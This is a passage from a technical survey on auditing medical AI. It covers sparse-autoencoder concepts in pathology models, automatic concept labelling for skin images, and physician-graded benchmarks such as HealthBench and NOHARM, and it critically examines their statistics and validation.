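Software and pathologists agreed on 56 of these 88 panels, or 64%. Chance agreement would be 56%, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.18. In every disagreement, the software labelled a feature as mixed while the pathologists saw a single pattern, mostly because the feature captured one kind of tissue structure that occurs in several diagnostic classes. Inflammation, for instance, can appear in both benign and cancerous tissue, so a feature that captures it would be scored as mixed if the score is based on diagnostic classes.

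A tissue fold or a blurred scan can occur with any diagnosis, so a feature that represents one could easily get the "mixed" label. An auditor who showed pathologists only features labelled "single meaning" might therefore discard evidence of a shortcut before anyone had looked at it.

Of the 88 panels in the table, 82 (93%) have a single meaning. The overall figure is 82%, so it must include at least a dozen panels that are not in the table. Two pathologists who agree that a feature has one meaning may still give it different names.

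Measurements such as cell counts can help check the name given to a feature. Le, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, found individual features whose activation closely followed the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in an image. They didn't find such features in a model trained on ordinary photographs. They caution that sparse autoencoders do not yet separate every meaning completely.

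How the images are made also affects whether experts can name them. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) started from random noise instead of using a generator trained on tissue, and adjusted each image to maximise the score a classifier built on UNI gave to a chosen class. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, assigned a class to each image. For nine types of colorectal tissue, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 on real images but 0.31 on the generated ones. Fat and lymphocytes were still easy to recognise, but the pathologists often disagreed about muscle and the connective tissue around tumours.

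In a second experiment, the researchers generated images from averages of similar embeddings. Agreement was 0.58 for the tissue types but only 0.11 for eleven types of cancer. Emb2Img's more realistic tissue is probably easier to name, but its generator, like MoPaDi's, may add structures of its own.

### Auditing a tumour detector

Once the concepts have names, they can help explain a classifier built on the same embeddings. Kim and colleagues audited one that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, using slides from two Dutch hospitals. They applied integrated gradients, the method described earlier for pixels, to the concepts. With all concepts at zero as the baseline, the contribution of concept j is

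IGⱼ = cⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂G(αc)/∂cⱼ dα

where G is the classifier's output and α raises all the activations together from zero to their real values. The contributions add up to the difference between the output for the real activations and the output for the baseline.

The researchers checked the ranking on 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled as tumour. Setting just the top five concepts to zero changed the label to "normal" for over 80% of them. This is good evidence that the classifier depends on the concepts ranked highest, regardless of what those concepts are called.

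The leading concept corresponded to sheets and cords of large cancer cells, and the second to a mixture of cancer cells and lymphocytes. Both are reasonable grounds for a diagnosis. The second also shows that a concept may combine two things a pathologist would name separately, so changing it doesn't reveal which of them the classifier uses. The paper describes only these two concepts in detail, and a shortcut ranked third or fourth could matter for many patients.

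Gene activity provided a check independent of the pathologists' judgement. In tissue from four patients, the leading concept's activation correlated at 0.49 with the activity of PIGR, a gene associated with epithelial cells, from which most breast cancers grow. The second concept was associated with a marker of B cells, a type of lymphocyte. These results support the names, but four patients are too few to show that the associations hold generally.

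The team also examined a classifier that predicts mutations in the EGFR gene, which help determine treatment for lung cancer. The two leading concepts showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the spaces inside glands. Across 530 patients, their correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33. The stronger correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in mutation status. Kim and colleagues call hobnailing a previously unrecognised marker of the mutation and say it needs validation in other patients. Confirming that it was previously unrecognised would also take a careful search of the older pathology literature.

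In another experiment, researchers raised the lymphocyte concepts in breast tumours from 76 patients, and a survival model then predicted a lower risk. They present this as a simulated trial of a treatment that gives patients more tumour-fighting lymphocytes. An auditor can conclude that the survival model associates lymphocytes with lower risk, but not that the treatment works.

### Suppressing tissue folds

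Thin slices of tissue sometimes fold when placed on glass. Kim and colleagues used these folds to test whether PICASSO could repair a classifier with a known flaw. They trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumours.

To find the concepts for folds, they labelled 1,000 folded and 1,000 clean patches and trained a simple classifier on the concept activations to tell the two apart. They used Emb2Img to examine the concepts the classifier relied on and kept five. Setting only the two strongest to zero removed the fold from more than 80 of 100 redrawn images.

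| Test | Sensitivity (share of tumours detected) |
|---|---|
| Folds occur with normal tissue, as in training | 0.990 |
| Folds occur with tumours | 0.612 |
| Folds occur with tumours, fold concepts suppressed | 0.950 |

These are averages over ten divisions of the data. Suppression reduced missed tumours from about 39 in 100 to 5 in 100, without retraining. However, an edit that pushed every image towards "tumour" would also raise sensitivity. The results should therefore include specificity, the share of normal images correctly classified as normal, but the paper gives only sensitivity for this test.

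This experiment tests repair more than detection, because the researchers already knew that folds were the problem and labelled 2,000 patches to find the right concepts. Testing detection would mean giving the flawed classifier to auditors who did not know about the folds and checking whether the fold concepts appeared near the top of their ranking.

### Finding scanner features without experts

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, look for unwanted features without asking experts to name them. They use 8,141 pairs of prostate tissue images, each pair showing the same tissue scanned with two set-ups. Since the tissue is the same, a feature that reliably distinguishes the two images must respond at least partly to how the image was made.

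Their autoencoder has 3,840 features and no fixed limit on how many can be active. It encourages sparsity with a penalty instead:

**Loss** = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ Σⱼ |cⱼ|

A larger λ penalises each active feature more, so fewer features are active. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell the set-ups apart and ranked the features by its weights. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They tested it on the two familiar set-ups and on four new ones, which differed in details such as the thickness of the tissue slice.

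| Mean AUC | Original embedding | All features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar set-ups | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four new set-ups | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| Thin slices (one of the four) | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |

The gains are small, and on thin slices the original embedding did best. The best average for the new set-ups came from removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features. This is hard to describe as removing the scanner's effect, because a set that large must include many features of the tissue itself. A classifier with only 340 inputs might also perform better on new data because it is simpler, whatever those inputs represent.

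The ranking could still save experts time. Some of the features found this way responded to the empty background, which clearly has no bearing on whether a cancer returns. Others responded to tissue, and a pathologist would need to decide whether removing them would also remove signs of disease. Witte and colleagues suggest a review by pathologists as future work.

### From a patch to a whole slide

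MoPaDi changed the prediction for single tiles. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) edited many tiles across a slide and reran the classifier on the whole slide.

SCALE first selects the concept most strongly associated with the target diagnosis. It then averages the activations of all 12,288 features in its dictionary over the ten tiles that show this concept most strongly. This average, p, is the concept's prototype. For each tile to be edited, SCALE moves the activations c towards the prototype:

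c′ = (1 − s)c + sp

The researchers normally set s to 0.9. They decode c′ and mix one part of the result with nine parts of the original embedding, which preserves much of the original tile. A diffusion model then draws the new tissue in overlapping windows, starting each window from the neighbouring tissue it has already drawn, to avoid visible seams. SCALE first edits the tiles with the most weight in the classifier's decision.

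The researchers tested nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides. Editing about 6% of the tiles brought the predicted probability of colon cancer close to 1. Changing the diagnosis of head and neck tumours from HPV-negative to HPV-positive (HPV is a virus that causes some of these cancers) was much harder. The probability passed 0.5 only after SCALE had edited half of the tiles, and reached about 0.7 after it had edited all of them. A model that changes its diagnosis when a small percentage of tiles are edited isn't necessarily faulty, since a pathologist would also diagnose cancer from a small area of tumour.

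SCALE's developers also tried changing one feature at a time, as PICASSO does, but this often caused unrelated changes or damaged the image. Their autoencoder and image generator differ from PICASSO's, so Emb2Img may not have the same problem, but the finding is a reason to check each edit before interpreting it. The prototype, by contrast, changes many features together, so an auditor can't tell which of them altered the diagnosis.

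In a blinded review, six board-certified pathologists assessed 30 cases, with two pathologists per case. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than those from two simpler versions of the method. In 58 of 60, they judged the edited image closer to the intended diagnosis than the original was. This review is better documented than PICASSO's, but it assessed something different, whether the images showed the intended tissue changes rather than what the classifier relied on.

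### Variance that the concepts do not explain

PICASSO's 30 active concepts explain just over 80% of the variance in the embeddings, which leaves up to 20% unexplained. The unexplained share is the error in the rebuilt embeddings divided by their total variation around the average embedding z̄:

**Unexplained share** = Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − ẑᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

This figure can overstate how complete a dictionary is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows, using language models, that when a single direction holds most of the variance, an autoencoder can score well by reproducing that direction and little else. If it reproduces that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is roughly the reported unexplained share divided by 1 − w, where w is the dominant direction's share of the total variance. In one extreme case, autoencoders explained 99.96%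 of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The variance of pathology embeddings may be spread much more evenly. But if 60% of it lay in one direction, such as the overall darkness of the stain, and the concepts fully explained that direction, an unexplained share of 20% would mean that they missed half of the remaining variance (0.2/0.4). Kim and colleagues do not report how the variance is distributed.

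*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes much of the error to features that the autoencoder has not yet learned, so the missing part is not necessarily noise. An artefact that occurs in few slides is likely to be one of these features, because learning it would barely reduce the average loss. Rare features can still affect many images. A feature active in 0.1% of PICASSO's training data, the cutoff for counting as a concept, would appear in about 120,000 patches.

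Kim and colleagues have a better argument for their dictionary than the explained variance. They ran several classifiers on the rebuilt embeddings, and the predictions hardly changed, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01. The information lost in rebuilding therefore usually makes little difference to these classifiers. But an average could hide a few large changes. If one prediction in 100 fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and the rest stayed the same, the average divergence would be only about 0.005. The result also doesn't cover classifiers that other developers build later, which might use information that these ones don't.

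Auditors can check this for each new tool by running it on both the original and the rebuilt embeddings, then showing pathologists the images whose scores differ most. If many of those images had pen marks or air bubbles, for example, the auditors would know that the tool responds to something the named concepts do not capture.

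## Concept labels written by models instead of experts

The time experts can spend limits how much of a model an audit can cover. Naming all of PICASSO's concepts, for example, would take each pathologist about 167 hours.

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) describes one of the few attempts to label a medical image collection thoroughly by hand. Two dermatologists chose 48 terms from the standard vocabulary for describing skin, such as "ulcer" and "scale". One dermatologist then marked which terms applied to each of 3,886 photographs. Even so, only 22 of the terms applied to at least 50 of the 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, and "blue" applied to five.

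Other dermatologists relabelled part of the collection and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, because a typical photograph has only three or four of the 48 concepts. If the figure counts every concept on every photograph, two people choosing three or four concepts at random would agree 87% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.54. Researchers who want a model to do the labelling have to test it against labels of this quality.

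### Matching photographs to medical text

Chanwoo Kim, Su-In Lee and colleagues built MONET (Medical Concept Retriever) to label concepts by learning from captions instead of expert labels, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. According to the code release, suinleelab's *MONET*, the training set was 105,550 skin images with accompanying text. About half were figures from research articles, and the rest came from 55 medical textbooks.

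MONET has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings of 768 numbers. The team started with the weights of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. They then trained MONET to place each skin image close to its own caption and far from the others in the same batch:

**Loss for image i** = −ln [exp(λsᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λsᵢⱼ)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction. The scaling factor λ is also learned. The loss is small when an image matches its own caption much better than any other. A second loss does the same for each caption.

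To look for an ulcer, MONET compares a photograph with the phrase "This is dermatology image of ulcer" and with the same phrase without the last word:

**Presence score** = exp(λs_c) / [exp(λs_c) + exp(λs_r)]

s_c is the similarity to the phrase with the concept and s_r the similarity to the phrase without it. If λ is 100 and the similarities are 0.27 and 0.25, the score is 0.88. The team averaged the scores from several phrasings.

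They compared the scores with SkinCon's labels for the 21 concepts that had at least 30 positive examples. An early version of the study, from 2023, gave these results on 1,645 photographs:

| Model | Mean AUC | Concepts with an AUC above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MONET | 0.766 | 19 of 21 |
| CLIP, without training on skin images | 0.692 | 9 of 21 |
| Network trained on the dermatologists' labels | 0.692 | 11 of 21 |

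That version concluded that MONET outperformed the network trained on expert labels. After journal publication, the University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) described the two as comparable. The comparison put the network trained on expert labels at a disadvantage, because it learned from only about 1,050 photographs and had around 20 positive examples for the rarest concepts. The result shows that captions can make up for a shortage of labels, but not that MONET labels as well as a dermatologist.

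An AUC of 0.766 is useful for comparing large groups of photographs but poor for labelling single ones. At that AUC, a threshold that flags 70% of the photographs with a concept will also flag roughly 30% of those without it. If 5% of photographs have the concept, about nine in ten of the flagged ones will lack it.

Newer systems still often mislabel SkinCon's concepts. *DermAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks structured labels against written descriptions of the same image. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 33% across 32 SkinCon concepts, compared with 30% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. On seven concepts in dermoscopic images, the system scored 65%. Each test used only 100 images, so the results for rare concepts are imprecise.

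### Using the scores in an audit

To audit a dataset, the MONET team compared the average embeddings of two groups of images, such as malignant and benign lesions:

**Concept difference** = (m₊ − m₋) · t_c

m₊ and m₋ are the two averages, and t_c is the embedding of the concept's text. A positive result means that the concept fits the first group better. Since this is an average over thousands of images, random errors in single images largely cancel out.

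The team applied this to about 71,000 ISIC images, using the 48 SkinCon terms and eight others, mostly for artefacts. Ulcers and erosions were associated with malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. The concept most strongly associated with benign lesions was an orange sticker. Kim told the University of Washington that doctors often used these stickers on children, whose lesions are usually benign. A classifier trained on these images could learn to treat the sticker as a sign that a lesion is benign.

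Redness was associated with benign lesions in images from Vienna but with malignant ones in images from Barcelona. The researchers trained a classifier on the 9,873 Vienna images and tested it on the 12,302 from Barcelona. The AUC fell from 0.885 in the internal test to 0.707.

To find which concepts went with the errors, the researchers grouped the test images by visual similarity. They compared each group with below-average accuracy to the most similar group with above-average accuracy, and ranked the concepts that were more prominent in the less accurate group. "Erythema" (redness from inflammation) and "salmon" were prominent in one such group. In that group, the classifier had labelled 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign, and it may have learned in Vienna that red lesions are harmless. When the researchers swapped the two hospitals, the group with the most errors was again reddish,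 but this time the classifier had labelled 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant.

The reversal is persuasive, but it is still a correlation, and both steps rely on MONET's redness labels. Tinting the Barcelona images and measuring the change in the classifier's score, as DeGrave and colleagues did with other classifiers, would test the explanation without MONET.

The team also tested the method on classifiers with a known flaw. They built 100 training sets in which a concept such as "crust" appeared in every malignant image and no benign one, then reversed the pattern in the test images. A planted concept came first on the list for at least one weak group in 59 runs, compared with 27 when CLIP supplied the scores.

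Random guessing would do almost as well as the 59% success rate. Each run had about 20 weak groups and, on average, two concepts that counted as correct, because planting one often introduced another. A program that named one of the 48 SkinCon concepts at random for each group would succeed in 57% of runs (1 − (46/48)²⁰). CLIP did worse than that, probably because it named the same few concepts for many groups. The gap between CLIP's score and the 59% shows that training on skin images helped, but the test doesn't show how far an auditor can trust the top concept for any one group.

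### Language models that describe features

MONET needs a person to supply the list of concepts. Language models can write the descriptions themselves, which is useful for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images and text, to describe features learned from 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The features came from the embeddings of two foundation models, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 features for which the images that activated them most strongly were most consistent in showing the same organs. They gave MedGemma five of these images per feature, along with details such as the scan type and body part, and it described what the images had in common.

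A separate run of MedGemma then received the same five images with five candidate descriptions, and picked the right description for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features. Guessing would average 20 out of 100.

The test is easier than it looks, because a broad description can still match best. If the other four descriptions concern knees and brains, "CT of the chest" will match best even when the feature responds to something much more specific in the chest. MedGemma could also have taken the body part from the accompanying details rather than from the image. The second run used the same images as the first, so the result doesn't show whether a description holds for new ones. The scans showed normal anatomy, so the study provides no evidence about signs of disease. No radiologist checked the descriptions, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key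 next step.

*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) used a harder test and included experts. It studied medical retrieval, in which a program finds passages that answer a medical question. Its main sparse autoencoder has 3,072 features, 64 of which are active for each text. A small version of MedGemma read the passages and questions that activated a feature most strongly, plus two passages that did not activate it, and wrote a description of the feature. A second run used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on passages from other articles.

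Such descriptions can explain a search error. One query asked for the laboratory tests that newborns on retinoid drugs need. The program ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. Features described as "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the wrong passage, and only "infant health" favoured the right one. If the descriptions are accurate, a doctor can see from them that the program gave too little weight to the patient's age.

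### What 27 correct out of 30 means

To test the descriptions, Bouchacourt and Brison asked five medical experts to judge 30 features, each paired with one passage. The feature was active on its passage in half the pairs. The experts read each description and rated how likely the feature was to be active on the passage, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30, with an AUC of 0.92.

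The sample was favourable because the researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, out of 2,379 that they had scored automatically. The experts therefore tested only descriptions from the top 2.5%. From the expert test alone, accuracy across all features could be about 51% if the remaining descriptions were useless and the experts had to guess, or 90% if those descriptions were just as good as the ones tested.

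Across all the scored features, the language model's predictions had an average AUC of 0.739. If its ratings for active and inactive passages followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 67% of passages correctly, or 20 out of 30. Doctors would probably do better than a small language model, so a random sample of features might have given a result between 20 and 27.

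Luck also helps some features reach the top 60. Each score is based on at most six passages, three where the feature is active and three where it is inactive. Random ratings would rank all three active passages above all three inactive ones 1 time in 20, which would produce about 119 perfect rankings among 2,379 features. Some of the top 60 would therefore probably score lower on new passages. The experts' success suggests that luck isn't the main explanation, unless they judged the same passages used for scoring.

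With 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' accuracy runs from 74% to 97%, even for the top 60. In all three errors, the experts thought an active feature was inactive, which suggests some descriptions were too narrow. The test was less suited to finding descriptions that are too broad, because unrelated passages are easy to reject. A passage on kidney disease would be a better test of a feature described as "kidney stones".

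### The case for replacing annotators

The strongest argument for automatic labels is scale. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, an article by the MONET team, says that detailed expert labels are very hard to obtain and that audits of large datasets are usually impossible without them. The team used MONET's scores to train a model that predicts malignancy from concepts alone. Automatic labels gave this model 3,968 training photographs, whereas dermatologists had labelled only 1,316, and it predicted malignancy better than a version trained on the dermatologists' labels. The scores are therefore useful for prediction, but a score can help predict cancer without measuring the concept it is named after.

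Automatic labels are also consistent and easy to repeat. MONET gives the same photograph the same score every time, while a dermatologist's standards may drift over a long session. If an auditor rewords a concept, MONET can rescore the whole collection, whereas experts would have to label it again. Other researchers can also reproduce MONET's scores.

But repeating a measurement doesn't correct a systematic error. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, found a likely example in SkinCon's labels. Among images of the same disease, the odds of an "erythema" label were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. At that ratio, if 80% of the images of a disease on light skin had the label, about 40% of those on dark skin would have it. Two concepts that don't depend on colour showed no such difference. Erythema was probably labelled less often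 on dark skin because redness is harder to see there in photographs and can look violet.

Li and colleagues then trained a model on these labels without giving it patients' skin types. On new images, it reproduced most of the difference, with an odds ratio of 0.25. They also tested three tools that use the model's own outputs to search for labelling errors. The task was to find images that SkinCon labelled as free of erythema although a caption checked by dermatologists mentioned it. The tools had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, while a guess based only on how often each disease has the label reached 0.72. Such tools can fail because a model that has learned to miss a sign will agree with labels that miss it too.

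The researchers could not confirm that the missing labels were errors, because the dermatologists who checked the captions had seen the same photographs. Their main analysis also included only 242 images of dark skin. Even so, the finding weakens the MONET team's result that MONET performed evenly across skin tones, which they measured against SkinCon. If both MONET and the dermatologist missed redness on dark skin, their agreement would count as success. MONET didn't train on SkinCon's labels, but the people who wrote its training captions may have had the same difficulty.

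This criticism applies equally to expert and automatic labels. Hiring more dermatologists to look at the same photographs might not help either, because resolving the question requires information from outside the photograph, such as findings from an in-person examination.

Vocabulary is another limit. *DermKG* (2026) argues that researchers should judge concept-based systems against the "information ceiling" of their vocabulary, since a system can't explain what its concepts leave out. SkinCon's list lacks blurriness, which the dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit recorded. MONET accepts any phrase, but someone has to think of the phrase, and MONET will probably do badly on patterns that captions rarely mention. Language models don't need a list, but they will still probably describe a feature in familiar terms. If an unknown artefact occurs mostly in chest scans, a language model may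 call the feature "chest".

The risk is greatest when the labeller resembles the model under audit. If both started from CLIP, a visual detail that CLIP doesn't encode could be missing from both. For the same reason, agreement between several language models is weak evidence that a label is correct, especially if the models come from the same family.

*Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) used a language model to convert experts' written descriptions into SkinCon's terms. Combining the results with existing expert labels produced a dataset five times the size of SkinCon. Because people had already examined the images, the labels did not depend on the model's ability to interpret them. The model could still misread the text, though, and its labels would lack anything the experts had missed.

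### Checking an automatic labeller

Automatic labels are good enough to suggest where auditors should look. Before auditors base conclusions on the labels, experts need to check a sample of them, and how that sample is chosen matters most. Auditors should draw it at random from everything the labeller has labelled, including features with low scores. If experts can review only a few, auditors can take some from each score range and weight the results accordingly. Looking only at the images with the highest scores, as two dermatologists did for some of MONET's concepts, can reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

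Experts should give their own labels before they see the model's. In one of SkinCon's checks, a dermatologist reviewed labels that were already filled in and accepted 97.6% of them, which may partly reflect a reluctance to overrule a colleague. If several experts label the same examples independently, how often they agree with each other shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from the model.

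The sample also needs difficult cases, such as related concepts and images with artefacts, and must include enough images from each group of patients to compare error rates. For signs that are hard to see in some patients, the experts need information beyond the photograph.

Such a check is practical because it needs only a sample of features. If about 90% of descriptions are right, auditors need roughly 140 randomly chosen features to estimate the share of correct descriptions to within five percentage points. At six passages per feature and a minute per passage, the check would take each expert 14 hours, compared with 238 hours for all 2,379 features that Bouchacourt and Brison scored. Separate estimates for different hospitals or skin tones would each need a sample of about the same size.

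## Medical language and multimodal models judged by physicians

An auditor can check the number a skin-cancer classifier outputs against a biopsy. A language model answers medical questions in paragraphs, and if the question is which disease a patient has, the auditor can still compare the answer with a known diagnosis. Medical advice has no single correct answer to compare it with. Two good doctors might order different tests for the same patient and disagree about how strongly to warn them, so a physician has to judge whether the advice is acceptable.

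The dermatologists and pathologists in the image audits named what a model responded to, whereas physicians who grade advice only identify where a model fails. To learn why it fails, auditors have to change the input and see what happens to the answer.

### Scoring an answer with HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to score this kind of advice. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that describe what a good reply should contain or avoid. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese clinical cases, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10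 points, with negative points for things a reply should avoid.

The score is the total for all the criteria a reply meets, divided by the most points it could have earned:

**Score** = Σ (points of the criteria met) / Σ (points of the positive criteria)

Suppose a parent tells a model that their seven-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.6 °C. At that age, a fever may be the only sign of a serious infection, so a doctor should examine the baby the same day. The parent reads in the model's reply that most fevers come from viruses and that they can wait until tomorrow to see whether this one passes. The reply also contains a question about whether the baby is feeding normally, advice against giving medicine without asking a doctor, and an instruction to call an ambulance if the baby struggles to breathe or is hard to wake.

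| Invented criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby examined the same day | +10 | No | 0 |
| Names warning signs that call for an ambulance | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Asks whether the baby is feeding normally | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Advises against giving medicine without medical advice | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the fever passes | −8 | Yes | −8 |

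The reply earns 12 of 30 possible points, or 40%. A reply that said only "Take your baby to be examined today" would earn 14 points, or 47%. The two scores are close, although only the second reply is safe.

*ClinConsensus* calls this way of scoring compensatory because points for one criterion make up for points lost on another. Its own cases have 30 criteria each, and a reply that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. That penalises thin answers, but a reply could still earn credit by meeting ten minor criteria and missing the vital one. An auditor would do better to report the most important criteria separately, such as the share of replies that miss something worth 9 or 10 points. Averages over many conversations can also hide dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower.

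### Checking a model grader against physicians

Physicians can't grade every reply from every new model, so OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-4.1, as the grader. For each criterion, GPT-4.1 takes the conversation and the reply as input and labels the criterion as met or not met. OpenAI also had physicians make the same kind of judgment, to test whether the grader could replace them.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a reply met a criterion, covering 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. OpenAI had measured agreement with an F1 score, calculated separately for "met" and "not met" and then averaged. GPT-4.1, the grader, scored 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.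 The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

The physicians' agreement with each other is a low bar. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and 77% of their judgements were "met". Two people who answered "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa is about 0.36 if every case is treated as having two graders, as 94% did. A model could match this level of agreement by doing well on easy cases and badly on hard ones.

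The check also covers only 34 general criteria. Most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to a single conversation, and the grader may do better or worse on those. Grading more conversations would not correct a systematic bias, such as giving too much credit to long replies.

### Scores of models and physicians

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve replies from September 2024 models by editing them, and that physicians who wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, unaided, were outscoring physicians.

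In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench for clinical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the launch scores. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, and replies written by physicians 43.7. Since the product raised the same model's score by about 11 points, auditors should test the product that clinicians will use.

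The physicians' low score is hard to interpret because this kind of scoring rewards coverage, and a doctor may leave out whatever seems obvious or unnecessary. The one-line reply about the feverish baby lost more than half its points for such omissions. In June 2026, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reported on a panel of physicians who compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant with replies written by other physicians. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated the model higher on accuracy, communication and completeness. A direct comparison like this avoids the scoring problem and is stronger evidence than a sum of points, provided the panel could not recognise the model by its style.

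### Rating the harm in medical advice

A high average score does not show how often a model's advice could hurt someone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to measure this, and the team expanded it in 2026 to include models as recent as GPT-5.5. Its 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details to protect the patients' identities.

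Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug. Removing duplicates left 4,249 actions. Twenty-nine board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9. Three physicians rated each action without seeing the others' ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
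| 9, 8 or 7 | The model should recommend the action | Severe, moderate or mild harm from omitting it |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The model should not recommend the action | Mild, moderate or severe harm from recommending it |

Wu and colleagues counted any three ratings within two points of each other as agreement, and report that the raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement under this rule, even though one physician expects mild harm and another severe harm. The 95.5% figure shows that the physicians agreed on what to do, but much less on how bad a mistake would be.

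The researchers counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. This rule prevents one anxious physician from inflating the results, but it probably misses some severe harms. If each physician independently recognised 80% of severe harms, all three would recognise only 51% of them (0.8³).

Even under this strict rule, the 24 systems in the main analysis showed potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Tools that search medical sources before they answer did best as a group. Every system was safer than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

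More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This is partly because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the reply implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor with a narrow question may not have wanted. The results therefore show what could happen if a doctor treated the reply as a complete plan, as some might. Doctors also leave things out themselves. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but often omitted suitable recommendations the model had given them.

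Omissions can also cluster in a few situations. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five replies, while Claude Opus scored 0 and three other models scored 0.2. In many other scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0 or 1.

Automatic grading is easier in NOHARM than in HealthBench because physicians have already decided which actions matter, so the grader only has to find those actions in the reply. On 1,410 such decisions, the grader's average kappa with three physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians. These kappas are weighted to give credit for near misses, so they are not directly comparable to the 0.36 for HealthBench, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the narrower task helps. OpenAI's models performed best both with the main grader, which used Google's Gemini,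 and with one based on Anthropic's Claude, so bias towards a grader's own developer probably did not determine the ranking.

The list of actions is a weaker point. Language models generated it, and the physicians checked that each action was plausible. If all eight models overlooked an important step, the list may lack it, and a reply that omits the step would not be penalised. Asking specialists to write their own plan before they see the list would reduce this risk.

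### When physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that physicians disagreed because some were stricter than others, which auditors could adjust for. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's "met" judgements and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

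Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the uncertainty lay in medicine itself, the rate was 13.4%. Physicians seem able to agree that a reply handles an open medical question well, but find it harder to agree when they lack facts about the patient, such as whether someone asking about a drug is pregnant.

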